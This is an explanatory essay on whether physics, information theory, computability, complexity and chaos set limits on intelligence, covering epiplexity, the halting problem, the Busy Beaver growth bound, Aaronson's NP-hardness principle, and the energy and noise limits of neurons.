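The rules of a board game decide who has won, so a program can check its results perfectly. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. It played 4.9 million games in three days, then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero did much the same in chess. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a language model that set itself programming problems and checked its answers by running the code. It improved at mathematics as well as programming, though it had already been trained on human text. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe work in which a neural network learned general sequence prediction from the output of randomly generated programs, without any real data.

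None of these systems violated the data processing inequality. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a short program could in principle find it by searching every line of play. Perfect play therefore contains almost no information beyond the rules, in either Shannon's sense or the algorithmic sense. But both measures assume unlimited computing power. For example, the number RSA-250 fully determines its two prime factors, so in Shannon's sense anyone who has seen it has all the information about them, however long they take to find.

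Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2026 for observers whose computing power is limited. They called it epiplexity, the word that Takahashi and Hayashi also use for information about an environment. The observer looks for the model $M$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

$$L(M) + L(X|M)$$

The first term is the length of the model in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. The model must run within the observer's computing budget. For the best such model, $L(M)$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn, and $L(X|M)$ is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

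A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 128-bit seed into a billion bits. An observer with unlimited computing power would find the seed and describe the whole output in a few thousand bits. To an observer with limited computing power, the output is a billion bits of noise with almost no epiplexity. Records of expert chess have more epiplexity. A limited observer cannot search every line of play, so its best model of the games has to include facts such as the value of a rook, common openings and typical traps. All of this follows from a page of rules, but the observer can't use it until some computation has derived it.

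Conway's Game of Life is an even simpler case. Its rule determines only whether a cell lives or dies, depending on its neighbours. You could predict any later state by applying the rule repeatedly, given enough computing power. If you had less, you might do better by learning about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and aren't described in the rule.

Deterministic computation can therefore increase epiplexity, even though it cannot increase Shannon information and hardly increases algorithmic information. Finzi and colleagues also found that the order of data matters, unlike in Shannon's theory. For example, the product of two large primes is easy to predict if you have already read the primes, but the primes look random if you read the product first.

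Epiplexity explains how a system can learn from self-play, but it does not measure intelligence. Its value changes with how much computation the observer can do, and Takahashi and Hayashi caution that a high value does not guarantee success at any goal. It also sets no maximum on how much a system could learn from a given set of rules.

### What computation cannot supply

Ashby's claim survives for facts that an agent's existing information does not settle. Suppose one of $N$ equally likely possibilities is true, and the agent receives a message of $b$ bits about it. However long the agent thinks, its chance of picking the right one is at most

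$$P(\text{correct}) \leq \frac{2^b}{N}$$

An agent with no information about 20 coin tosses guesses them all correctly about once in a million attempts. A 10-bit message can raise its success rate to at most once in 1,024 attempts. AlphaZero could work out how to play chess well because the rules determine which moves are best, but it could not have worked out the rules of a game that nobody had described to it.

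Many real problems involve both kinds of ignorance. A chemist designing a drug can in principle calculate some of its effects from known physics, but has to observe which mutations a particular patient carries. More computing power reduces the number of experiments needed, but not always to zero.

A clever agent can also choose more informative observations. For example, an agent might have to identify one of a million equally likely objects by asking yes-or-no questions. If it asks about one object at a time, its first question yields about 0.00002 bits on average. A question that splits the remaining objects in half yields one bit, and 20 such questions are enough. No yes-or-no question can yield more than one bit on average, so no agent, however intelligent, can reliably identify the object with fewer than 20.

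An agent's information about facts it could not have deduced can grow no faster than the agent receives bits from outside. This limit holds for cells, brains and computers, and it follows from probability theory, so it is more secure than any of the proposed laws of intelligence. It is very loose for machines, because a single optical fibre can carry more than $10^{14}$ bits a second, about 16 orders of magnitude more than *E. coli* gets from its surroundings, and an agent can always add more fibres and sensors. The limit does not cover how much an agent can deduce from what it receives, which depends on its algorithms and computing power.

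## Are there limits that more computing power cannot lift?

An agent can have all the information it needs and still fail to work out the answer. More computing power usually helps, but not always. Mathematicians have proved that no program can answer certain questions in every case. Other problems seem to get harder so quickly as they grow that a computer a thousand times faster can solve only slightly larger ones. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors soon ruin a forecast, however much computation goes into it.

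### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite list of rules. It can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Some programs stop with an answer and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether a program will stop.

Ord's *Hypercomputation* sets out the proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that a program $H$ could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input.

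1. Use $H$ to build a program $H_1$, which determines whether any given program halts when its input is its own code.
2. Turn $H_1$ into $H_2$, which does the opposite of what $H_1$ finds. If the given program would halt, $H_2$ runs forever, and if it would run forever, $H_2$ halts.
3. Give $H_2$ its own code. It now halts if and only if it runs forever, which is impossible, so $H$ cannot exist.

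You can still run a program and see whether it stops, but while it is running, you may not know whether it ever will.

The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that no physical process can compute what a Turing machine cannot, even with unlimited time, energy and memory. Quantum computers are compatible with the thesis because it limits what a machine can compute, not how fast. If the thesis is true, no brain or AI can solve the halting problem, which Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve.

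In 2002 Ord thought scientists had accepted this claim on remarkably weak evidence. Clever people had failed to design a more powerful machine that anyone could build, but that might only show that the problem is hard. He has since called the claim very plausible, though still unproven.

The thesis does rule out one kind of intelligence explosion. In Solomonoff's toy model, computing speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. Each stage is half as long as the one before but twice as fast, so every stage contains the same number of operations. With enough memory, such a machine could run any program for infinitely many steps and switch on a lamp if the program ever halted. A lamp still dark after four years would show that the program never halts, so the machine would have solved the halting problem.

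### A universal limit on growth

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the Busy Beaver function, $BB(n)$. It is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with $n$ states takes when started on a blank tape, excluding machines that never halt. The states are numbered sets of rules that the machine can switch between. The function's first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The sixth is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, $10^{10^{10^{\cdots}}}$.

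Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, argues that if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, no directly measurable quantity can grow faster than this function. Suppose that a quantity $f$ did, so that $f(n)$ was greater than $BB(n)$ for every $n$ from some number $K$ onwards. Anyone who measured $f$ could then solve the halting problem:

1. Take a program with $n$ states and an input of length $l$. Build a machine that writes the input on a blank tape and then runs the program, which takes $n + l$ states.
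2. If this machine ever halts, it does so within $BB(n+l)$ steps.
3. Measure $f(n+l)$ and $f(K)$, and run the machine for the larger number of steps. This is always more than $BB(n+l)$.
4. If the machine has not halted by then, it never will.

The argument works even if nobody knows $K$, because under the thesis no physical arrangement can compute the answer, whether or not anyone would recognise it.

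Other laws of physics already prevent many quantities from growing this fast. The distance between two spacecraft would soon have to grow faster than light travels. But Ord considers a system that switches between two states, with each wait longer than the last. Waits that grew faster than the Busy Beaver function would not obviously violate any known law, since they would not need great speed, mass or energy, so only the thesis rules them out. Even if some physical process could compute things that a Turing machine cannot, a similar but faster-growing function would limit growth, provided the process was no more powerful than some idealised machine with a fixed source of extra answers.

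This is a candidate for a universal growth law. It would apply to every substrate and every measurable quantity, including any score for intelligence. It gives an exact function and follows from an assumption that most physicists and computer scientists accept.

But this limit would not constrain anything people are likely to build. An AI whose score reached $10^{10^n}$ after $n$ seconds would be well within it. The law restricts only what happens in the long run, so no finite set of measurements could violate it. Ord expects the limit to have no practical effect, but he finds it interesting that physics might set any universal limit on growth.

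Ord mentions a much tighter limit in passing. A civilisation that gathers matter and energy at the speed of light can reach a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time, so its resources can grow only with the cube of time in the long run. After $t$ years, the volume of the sphere is growing by a fraction of

$$\frac{3}{t}$$

per year. That is 3 percent a year after a century, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.0003 percent after a million. The civilisation could grow faster for a while by making fuller use of what it had already reached. This limits resources, and therefore memory and computing speed, but not how well a mind uses them. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, even cubic growth must eventually end.

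### Have we already reached the ceiling?

Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. A computer that can do this is called universal. Given enough time and memory, every universal computer can compute the same things, and if the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, nothing in nature can compute more. Some people conclude that intelligence has already reached a kind of ceiling.

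In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposes a new law of nature, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which no system can carry out more sophisticated computations than Turing machines or cellular automata such as the Game of Life. He also claims that almost any process that is not obviously simple reaches this maximum. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

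Wolfram's main evidence is how well simple programs reproduce patterns in nature. This is suggestive, but it does not rule out a natural process that uses continuous quantities to compute more than any program can. Even if he is right, the limit he proposes on computation has little to do with intelligence. Rule 110, a simple program that updates a row of coloured cells, already reaches that limit, so a physicist's greater intelligence must come from something else.

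In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind could understand. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation, so a mind that we could never understand would have to do something other than compute. Machines may think faster or remember more, but Deutsch regards these as differences of degree, which people can reduce by using computers themselves. On this view, no machine could surpass our understanding in the way that ours surpasses a chimpanzee's.

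One weakness in the argument is the step from computing to explaining. A chimpanzee's brain may also contain everything needed for a universal computer, yet no chimpanzee has learned calculus. Deutsch answers that people also have a kind of program that creates explanations. Nobody knows how this program works, so nobody can yet show that it can create every possible explanation.

Differences in speed and memory can also be decisive. Someone who has to act today isn't helped by being able to understand something eventually. Pythia 1B, the small language model that Takahashi and Hayashi studied, performs about two billion arithmetic operations for each token. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, without stopping, would need more than 600 years to produce a single token. That person could in principle compute everything the model does, but too slowly to use it to answer a letter.

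Deutsch could still be right that people can understand whatever machines discover. In November 2026, after AI systems had proved a series of famous conjectures, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that understanding the proofs might take years. If mathematicians need years to understand each month of machine output, they will keep falling further behind, even if no single proof is beyond them.

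### Could hardness be a law of physics?

Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem very hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, you look up only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form more than $10^{2200}$ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

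Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those where a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. Finding large groups of mutual friends is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

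Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) proposes treating this difficulty as a principle of physics, like the ban on perpetual motion. His *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the principle as "There is no physical means to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time." This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP because it covers quantum computers and any other device that physics allows.

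Aaronson also stated his principle with specific numbers. His example is the problem of deciding whether a network of $10^8$ points, some of them joined by lines, contains $10^7$ points that are all joined to one another. According to the principle, no physical procedure can solve this problem for every such network with a success rate of at least two thirds, even in $10^{80}$ seconds, which is more than $10^{62}$ times the age of the universe.

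Aaronson's evidence is the failure of devices that seemed promising. One NP-complete problem is to decide whether lines of a given total length can connect a set of points. Some people claimed that soap films find the shortest connecting lines, because a film tends to shrink. Aaronson tried this with glass plates, copper pegs and soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually found the best solution. With more pegs, it often settled on a worse one, and it sometimes gave a different result when he dipped the same arrangement again.

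Quantum computers cannot solve large search problems by brute force. They can represent all the possible solutions at once, but a measurement reveals only one. In the 1990s Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that a quantum computer needs at least about $\sqrt{N}$ steps to find one marked item among $N$ if it cannot exploit any structure in the problem. For a puzzle with 1,000 yes-or-no variables, it would need about $3 \times 10^{150}$ steps instead of $10^{301}$, which is still far more than the $10^{120}$ operations Lloyd estimated for the whole history of the universe.

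If physicists accepted the principle, it would constrain new theories. Aaronson argues that it would rule out time travel into the past, small departures from the linear equations of quantum mechanics, and storing numbers with unlimited precision. Each of these would let a computer solve NP-complete problems quickly.

Aaronson argues that his principle can count as a law of physics even though it only makes something slow rather than forbidding it outright, because the same is true of the second law of thermodynamics. The molecules in a box of gas will eventually all gather on one side by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of molecules. He admits an important difference, that a purely mathematical discovery could refute his principle but not the second law.

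This limit is more closely connected to intelligence than any other limit on computation. If NP-complete problems were easy, a computer could quickly find the smallest circuit that reproduces a table of stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. This description would capture the patterns in the data and might allow good predictions. Aaronson thinks that people who could always find one would be "almost like gods". If his principle is true, no mind, whatever it is made of, can quickly learn the best explanation of arbitrary data.

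### What AI systems proved in late 2026

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but AI systems had settled several related questions. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies relied. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is an NP-complete problem in which one has to satisfy a long list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three statements is true".

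The new algorithms are subexponential, so their running time grows more slowly than any fixed exponential. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The program Lean verified OpenAI's proof. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences.

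On 23 November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The permanent is a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers by adding and multiplying, and the proofs show that the number of these operations needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

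The next day OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers, called matrices, grows roughly as $n^{9/4}$. Doubling $n$ multiplies the work by at least about 4.8 for large tables, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. Multiplying matrices takes up most of a neural network's running time, so this sets a minimum amount of work that faster hardware cannot reduce. A network could avoid this limit by approximating the product or by using a different design.

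These results give reasons both to trust and to doubt Aaronson's principle. The proofs of minimum computing requirements make it more believable that P ≠ NP is both true and provable, and Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof is not far off. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, also believes that P ≠ NP, but he sees no good way to prove it and does not expect a proof in his lifetime. But the exponential time hypothesis had also seemed safe to many experts, and its fall is a reason to be cautious about basing a law of physics on an unproved conjecture.

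### Hard problems are often easy in practice

NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and the problems people want to solve may be much easier. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is a standard example of a hard problem. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01 percent of the best. In May 2004, after about 85 years of processor time spread over many machines, they proved that it was the shortest possible. Trying every tour would have been infeasible, but their methods could exploit structure in the map.

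Software for problems like 3-SAT shows the same pattern. It routinely solves industrial problems with very large numbers of variables but can fail on small puzzles designed to be difficult. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new subexponential algorithm will never beat this software in practice. He also writes that, apart from breaking codes, people are running out of real problems for which they would still need P = NP.

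If P = NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could quickly find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. Many people took this as a sign of how much P = NP would change. AI systems have since proved the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures without such an algorithm. They only needed to prove the theorems that mathematicians cared about, not every theorem.

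A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not show how often hard cases arise. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes this as one of the field's central open questions. In 1995 Impagliazzo described a possible world called Heuristica, where hard cases exist but are almost impossible to come across. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that we do not live in Heuristica, since a secure code needs problems that are hard nearly every time. If that assumption is correct, even a very intelligent machine will not be able to break some codes, but this would not stop it from designing drugs or engines better than people do.

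### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement has an initial error $\delta$, the error after a time $t$ is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures how quickly errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens at

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Making the initial measurement ten times more precise adds $(\ln 10)/\lambda$ to this time, however precise it already was. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe this as a logarithmic return on precision.

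On an ideal billiard table, an error in a ball's direction might grow tenfold at each collision. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) calculates that an initial error of one part in $10^{100}$ would then become large after about 100 collisions, and each extra decimal place of precision would extend the forecast by one collision. Outside influences shorten the forecast further. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of people standing near the table makes the balls' motion uncertain after six or seven collisions. For molecules in a gas, the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe has the same effect after about 50 collisions.

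According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed weather simulations are useful for about 10 days, after which they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that a tenfold reduction in current errors in the starting conditions would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. The formula also gives five days if errors double every day and a half.

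Further gains in precision would probably extend weather forecasts by less. Edward Lorenz, who discovered the chaotic behaviour of simple weather models, argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. A more precise measurement removes the larger errors but leaves the small, fast-growing ones. If the first tenfold gain in precision added five days to the forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before, all of them together could never add more than ten days. Forecasts would then have a fixed time limit that no amount of precision or computing power could extend.

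AI weather models have improved forecasts, but the gains are consistent with such a limit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures. If errors double every day and a half, reducing them by 20 percent extends the useful range of a forecast by about half a day.

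A more radical test in 2025 seemed to put the horizon much further away, but it used information about the later weather, which no real forecaster has. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, for days in 2020 to make its forecasts match the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at 10 days by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so much of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

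Such models may also be unable to measure the horizon. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small errors grow much too slowly in an AI weather model, compared with a detailed physical simulation. A model that lacks the butterfly effect could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Chaos limits some abilities much more than others. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, but climate records show that July will probably be warmer than January. An agent that keeps observing and correcting a system may not need to forecast far ahead, just as a cyclist can stay upright without predicting every wobble. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make some human behaviour unpredictable, and people therefore harder to manipulate, but they say nobody yet knows how much chaos in neurons affects what people do.

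### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Even without chaos, no predictor can be right about everything, because it is part of the world it predicts. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that for any device there is a yes-or-no question about the world that the device cannot be sure of answering correctly.

Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and never merge two states into one, and a computer has to answer a question today about the state of the universe tomorrow. Let $H$ be the set of all the states the universe could be in tomorrow if the computer answers "yes". The question is whether tomorrow's state will lie outside $H$. If the computer answers "yes", the state will be in $H$, and if it answers "no", the state will be outside $H$, so either answer is wrong.

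More time or computing power would not help. The result holds even for a computer that could solve the halting problem. It also holds if someone had put the correct answer into the computer's memory beforehand, because the computer would still have to give the wrong one. The result applies to memories of the past as well as to predictions. The argument resembles Turing's proof, but *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that it also works in a universe with finitely many states, where Turing's proof does not apply in the same way.

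Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both always be right about each other's conclusions if each can be set up independently of the other. If one tries to match the other's answer while the other tries to give the opposite, one of them must fail. Two equally capable AI systems playing a game against each other therefore cannot both be certain what the other will do, however intelligent they become.

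This limit is universal but narrow. Wolpert points out that it often does not matter, because for any particular question, some device could answer correctly. His example works because the question refers to the computer's own answer and reverses it.

Many predictions that affect their own outcome do not have this problem. Suppose publishing a forecast of election turnout makes some people stay at home, and actual turnout is 70 percent minus a fifth of the forecast. A forecast of 70 percent would lead to a turnout of 56 percent. But a forecaster who knows about the effect can solve $x = 70 - x/5$ and publish 58.3 percent, which will be correct.

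## Have brains reached a physical limit?

Limits on information and computability apply to every mind, but minds made of neurons may face tighter ones. In *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), the science writer Douglas Fox argued that evolution could improve the human brain in several ways, but that, because of physics, each would soon require too much energy or add too much delay or noise. He drew heavily on the work of the Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin.

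### Bigger, faster or better connected

The simplest way to improve a brain would be to add neurons, but neurons use a lot of energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* found that rodent and primate brains use roughly the same energy per neuron, so a brain with twice as many neurons needs about twice as much energy.

In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only about 60 percent more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a human, about 86 billion, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. In primates, most neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stay small even in larger brains, which helps explain why the human brain weighs only 1.4 kilograms.

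A larger brain is also slower, because signals have further to go. They travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, and a thicker axon carries them faster. But doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and raises the speed by only about 40 percent. At that rate, doubling the speed takes an axon four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and takes up 16 times the volume. Thickening all the axons that join the brain's two halves would also push the halves apart, so signals would have even further to travel.

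Extra connections take up space too. Connecting every pair of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ connections, millions of times more than the brain has. As brains get larger, wiring fills a growing share of their volume, and each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others. Large brains save wiring by dividing into specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them.

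How much these quantities matter for intelligence is less certain. The neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke concluded in 2005 that the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their signals predict a species' intelligence better than brain size does. Humans have about 16 billion cortical neurons. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* gives this as the highest number recorded in any mammal, but a 2014 count found about 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale. Either the number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence or these whales are more intelligent than anyone has shown. Fox also cited brain scans in which people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs, but in 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues found no such link in scans of more than a thousand people.

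### Noise in thin axons

Smaller neurons would ease several of these problems at once, because they could sit closer together and use less energy. According to Laughlin, noise from ion channels stops them from shrinking much further. These channels are proteins that open and close pores in a neuron's membrane. They can produce a false signal as follows:

1. Heat jostles a closed sodium channel until it opens by chance. The voltage across the membrane affects only how likely this is.
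2. Sodium ions flow in through the open channel and raise the voltage inside the axon. The thinner the axon, the more the current from one channel raises it.
3. The higher voltage makes nearby sodium channels more likely to open, and each one that opens raises the voltage further.
4. Once the voltage is high enough, a spike (the electrical pulse that neurons use as a signal) travels along the axon, although nothing upstream triggered it.

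Thick axons avoid this by averaging over many channels. Suppose a patch of membrane has $N$ channels, each open with probability $p$. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the typical fluctuation in the current, as a fraction of its average, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

If each channel has a one in ten chance of being open, the current fluctuates by about 3 percent with 10,000 channels and by 30 percent with 100.

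*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) simulated the random opening and closing of ion channels in axons. An axon 200 nanometres wide, the average for some fibres in the cerebellum, produced about one false spike a second. False spikes become exponentially more frequent as axons get thinner, and they disrupt communication below a width of 80 to 100 nanometres. The thinnest known axons are about 100 nanometres wide, so evolution seems to have made them nearly as thin as the noise allows.

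Noise also blurs the timing of genuine spikes. In the 200-nanometre axon, each spike carried about 3.5 bits where it started but only 2.6 bits two millimetres further on. The same effects appeared in models of rodent and squid axons, which have different channels and work at very different temperatures.

This is the best evidence that brains have reached a physical limit, but the limit depends on how ion channels work. A stiffer channel would open by accident less often, but it would take more energy to operate. Adding channels reduces noise but also uses more energy, and Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002) calculated that there is a most efficient number, beyond which the reduction in noise is not worth the extra energy. Laughlin himself doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light, and thinks diminishing returns are more likely.

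Birds give another reason to doubt that mammals have found the best possible compromise. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In 2022, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found that a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much glucose as a typical mammal's. Nobody knows whether a brain as large as ours could have neurons that are packed this densely and use this little glucose.

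### How far is the brain from Landauer's limit?

At Landauer's limit, a 20-watt brain at body temperature could erase about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second, or nearly 80 billion per neuron (*Does a label survive the loop?*, 2026). The physicist David Wolpert accepted this kind of calculation as a rough upper bound in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). He warned that a rigorous version would be a large research project, partly because the brain keeps taking in new data while it computes.

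The amount of computation the brain does with its energy is much harder to estimate. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith found it plausible that a computer with the right software could match the brain's abilities using $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations a second. An efficient conventional circuit erases about 512 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. At Landauer's limit, even $10^{17}$ of these multiplications a second would need only 0.15 watts.

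Carlsmith's range comes mostly from counting neurons, synapses and spikes, a method that could mislead. He points out that counting the transistors in a graphics chip in a similar way would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about 200,000.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated that the cortex spends 0.1 watts on computation and 3.5 watts on sending signals over long distances. Even counting only the 0.1 watts, they found that neurons get about $10^8$ times fewer bits per joule than the physical optimum. The split depends on what counts as computation, and a 2020 version of their analysis gave 0.2 watts and a ratio of about 20. That difference is small compared with a factor of $10^8$.

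A brain working on a task uses only about 5 percent more energy than a brain at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). Most of a brain's energy goes to keeping it alive and ready to think.

Brains use far more energy than the physical minimum. In an interview, *The Thermodynamic Limits of Intelligence* (Frankel, 2022), Wolpert suggests that this is because brains had to be built from noisy neurons, despite strong selection pressure to use less energy.

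### Cells copy information much more efficiently

Other machinery inside living cells works far closer to Landauer's limit. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins by joining amino acids in a set order, use about 26 times the minimum energy, according to *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017). Choosing one of 20 equally common amino acids requires 4.3 bits of information, and a ribosome uses four molecules of ATP, the cell's main fuel, to add each amino acid. That is about one ATP per bit, and one ATP supplies nearly 28 times Landauer's minimum at room temperature.

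Neurons use far more energy per bit. In 1998 Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson estimated the energy that cells in a blowfly's eye use to transmit visual information. The table compares their estimates with those for proteins and DNA.

| Process | ATP molecules per bit | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein | about 1 | 26 |
| Copying DNA | 6 | 165 |
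| Sending a signal across a synapse | about $10^4$ | about $3 \times 10^5$ |
| Signalling within a light-sensing cell | $10^6$ to $10^7$ | $3 \times 10^7$ to $3 \times 10^8$ |

Neurons are less efficient than ribosomes partly because a ribosome works in one place, one molecule at a time, while a spike may have to cross the brain within milliseconds, stand out from the noise and reach thousands of synapses. After a spike, a human neuron needs something like a billion ATP molecules to pump the ions back. The inefficiency therefore seems to come from fast signalling over long distances rather than from biochemistry in general.

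The ribosome's efficiency does not prove that evolution selected for it. Kempes and colleagues say that most chemical processes able to do the same job might be about as efficient. Their minimum leaves out the work of gathering amino acids from the surrounding fluid, so ribosomes may be closer to the true limit than the table suggests. Whole cells can be less efficient. The smallest bacteria use much of their energy to replace damaged proteins, so each amino acid that contributes to their growth takes over ten times as much energy as in the largest bacteria.

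### Ten bits a second

People act on very little of the information their brains receive. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

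People take in information slowly even when they don't have to move their fingers. In one record-breaking attempt to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. Rates on other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects. By contrast, the colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

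Noisy neurons cannot explain the difference, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain handles one train of thought at a time because nervous systems first evolved to steer a body, which can follow only one path at once. If this speculative explanation is right, the bottleneck is a result of evolutionary history. Zheng and Meister expect machines to work much faster.

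The figure also leaves out most of the brain's work. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, so pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing. It also doesn't measure how difficult a decision is. A chess grandmaster who spends three minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces less than 0.03 bits a second, but may need years of training and much calculation to choose well. A low rate of output is therefore not evidence that intelligence has reached its limit.

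Memory does not seem to be full either. Someone who memorised 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would take in about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits, a tiny fraction of what the brain's synapses could store. This comparison assumes that people learn little from what they perceive unconsciously. Zheng and Meister defend that assumption but cannot prove it.

### Does intelligence repay its cost?

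Brains may have stopped growing because of the food supply. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated how long a primate must spend feeding to support its body and brain. A body's energy needs grow roughly as its mass $M$ to the power 0.75, but the energy a primate gathers in an hour grows only as $M^{0.526}$. The hours needed to feed the body alone therefore grow as

$$\frac{M^{0.75}}{M^{0.526}} = M^{0.224}$$

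so an animal twice as heavy must feed for about 17 percent longer. Each billion neurons adds about 6 kilocalories a day. Great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding food, which leaves them little room for both a large body and a large brain. On the same diet, a human would have to feed for more than nine hours a day.

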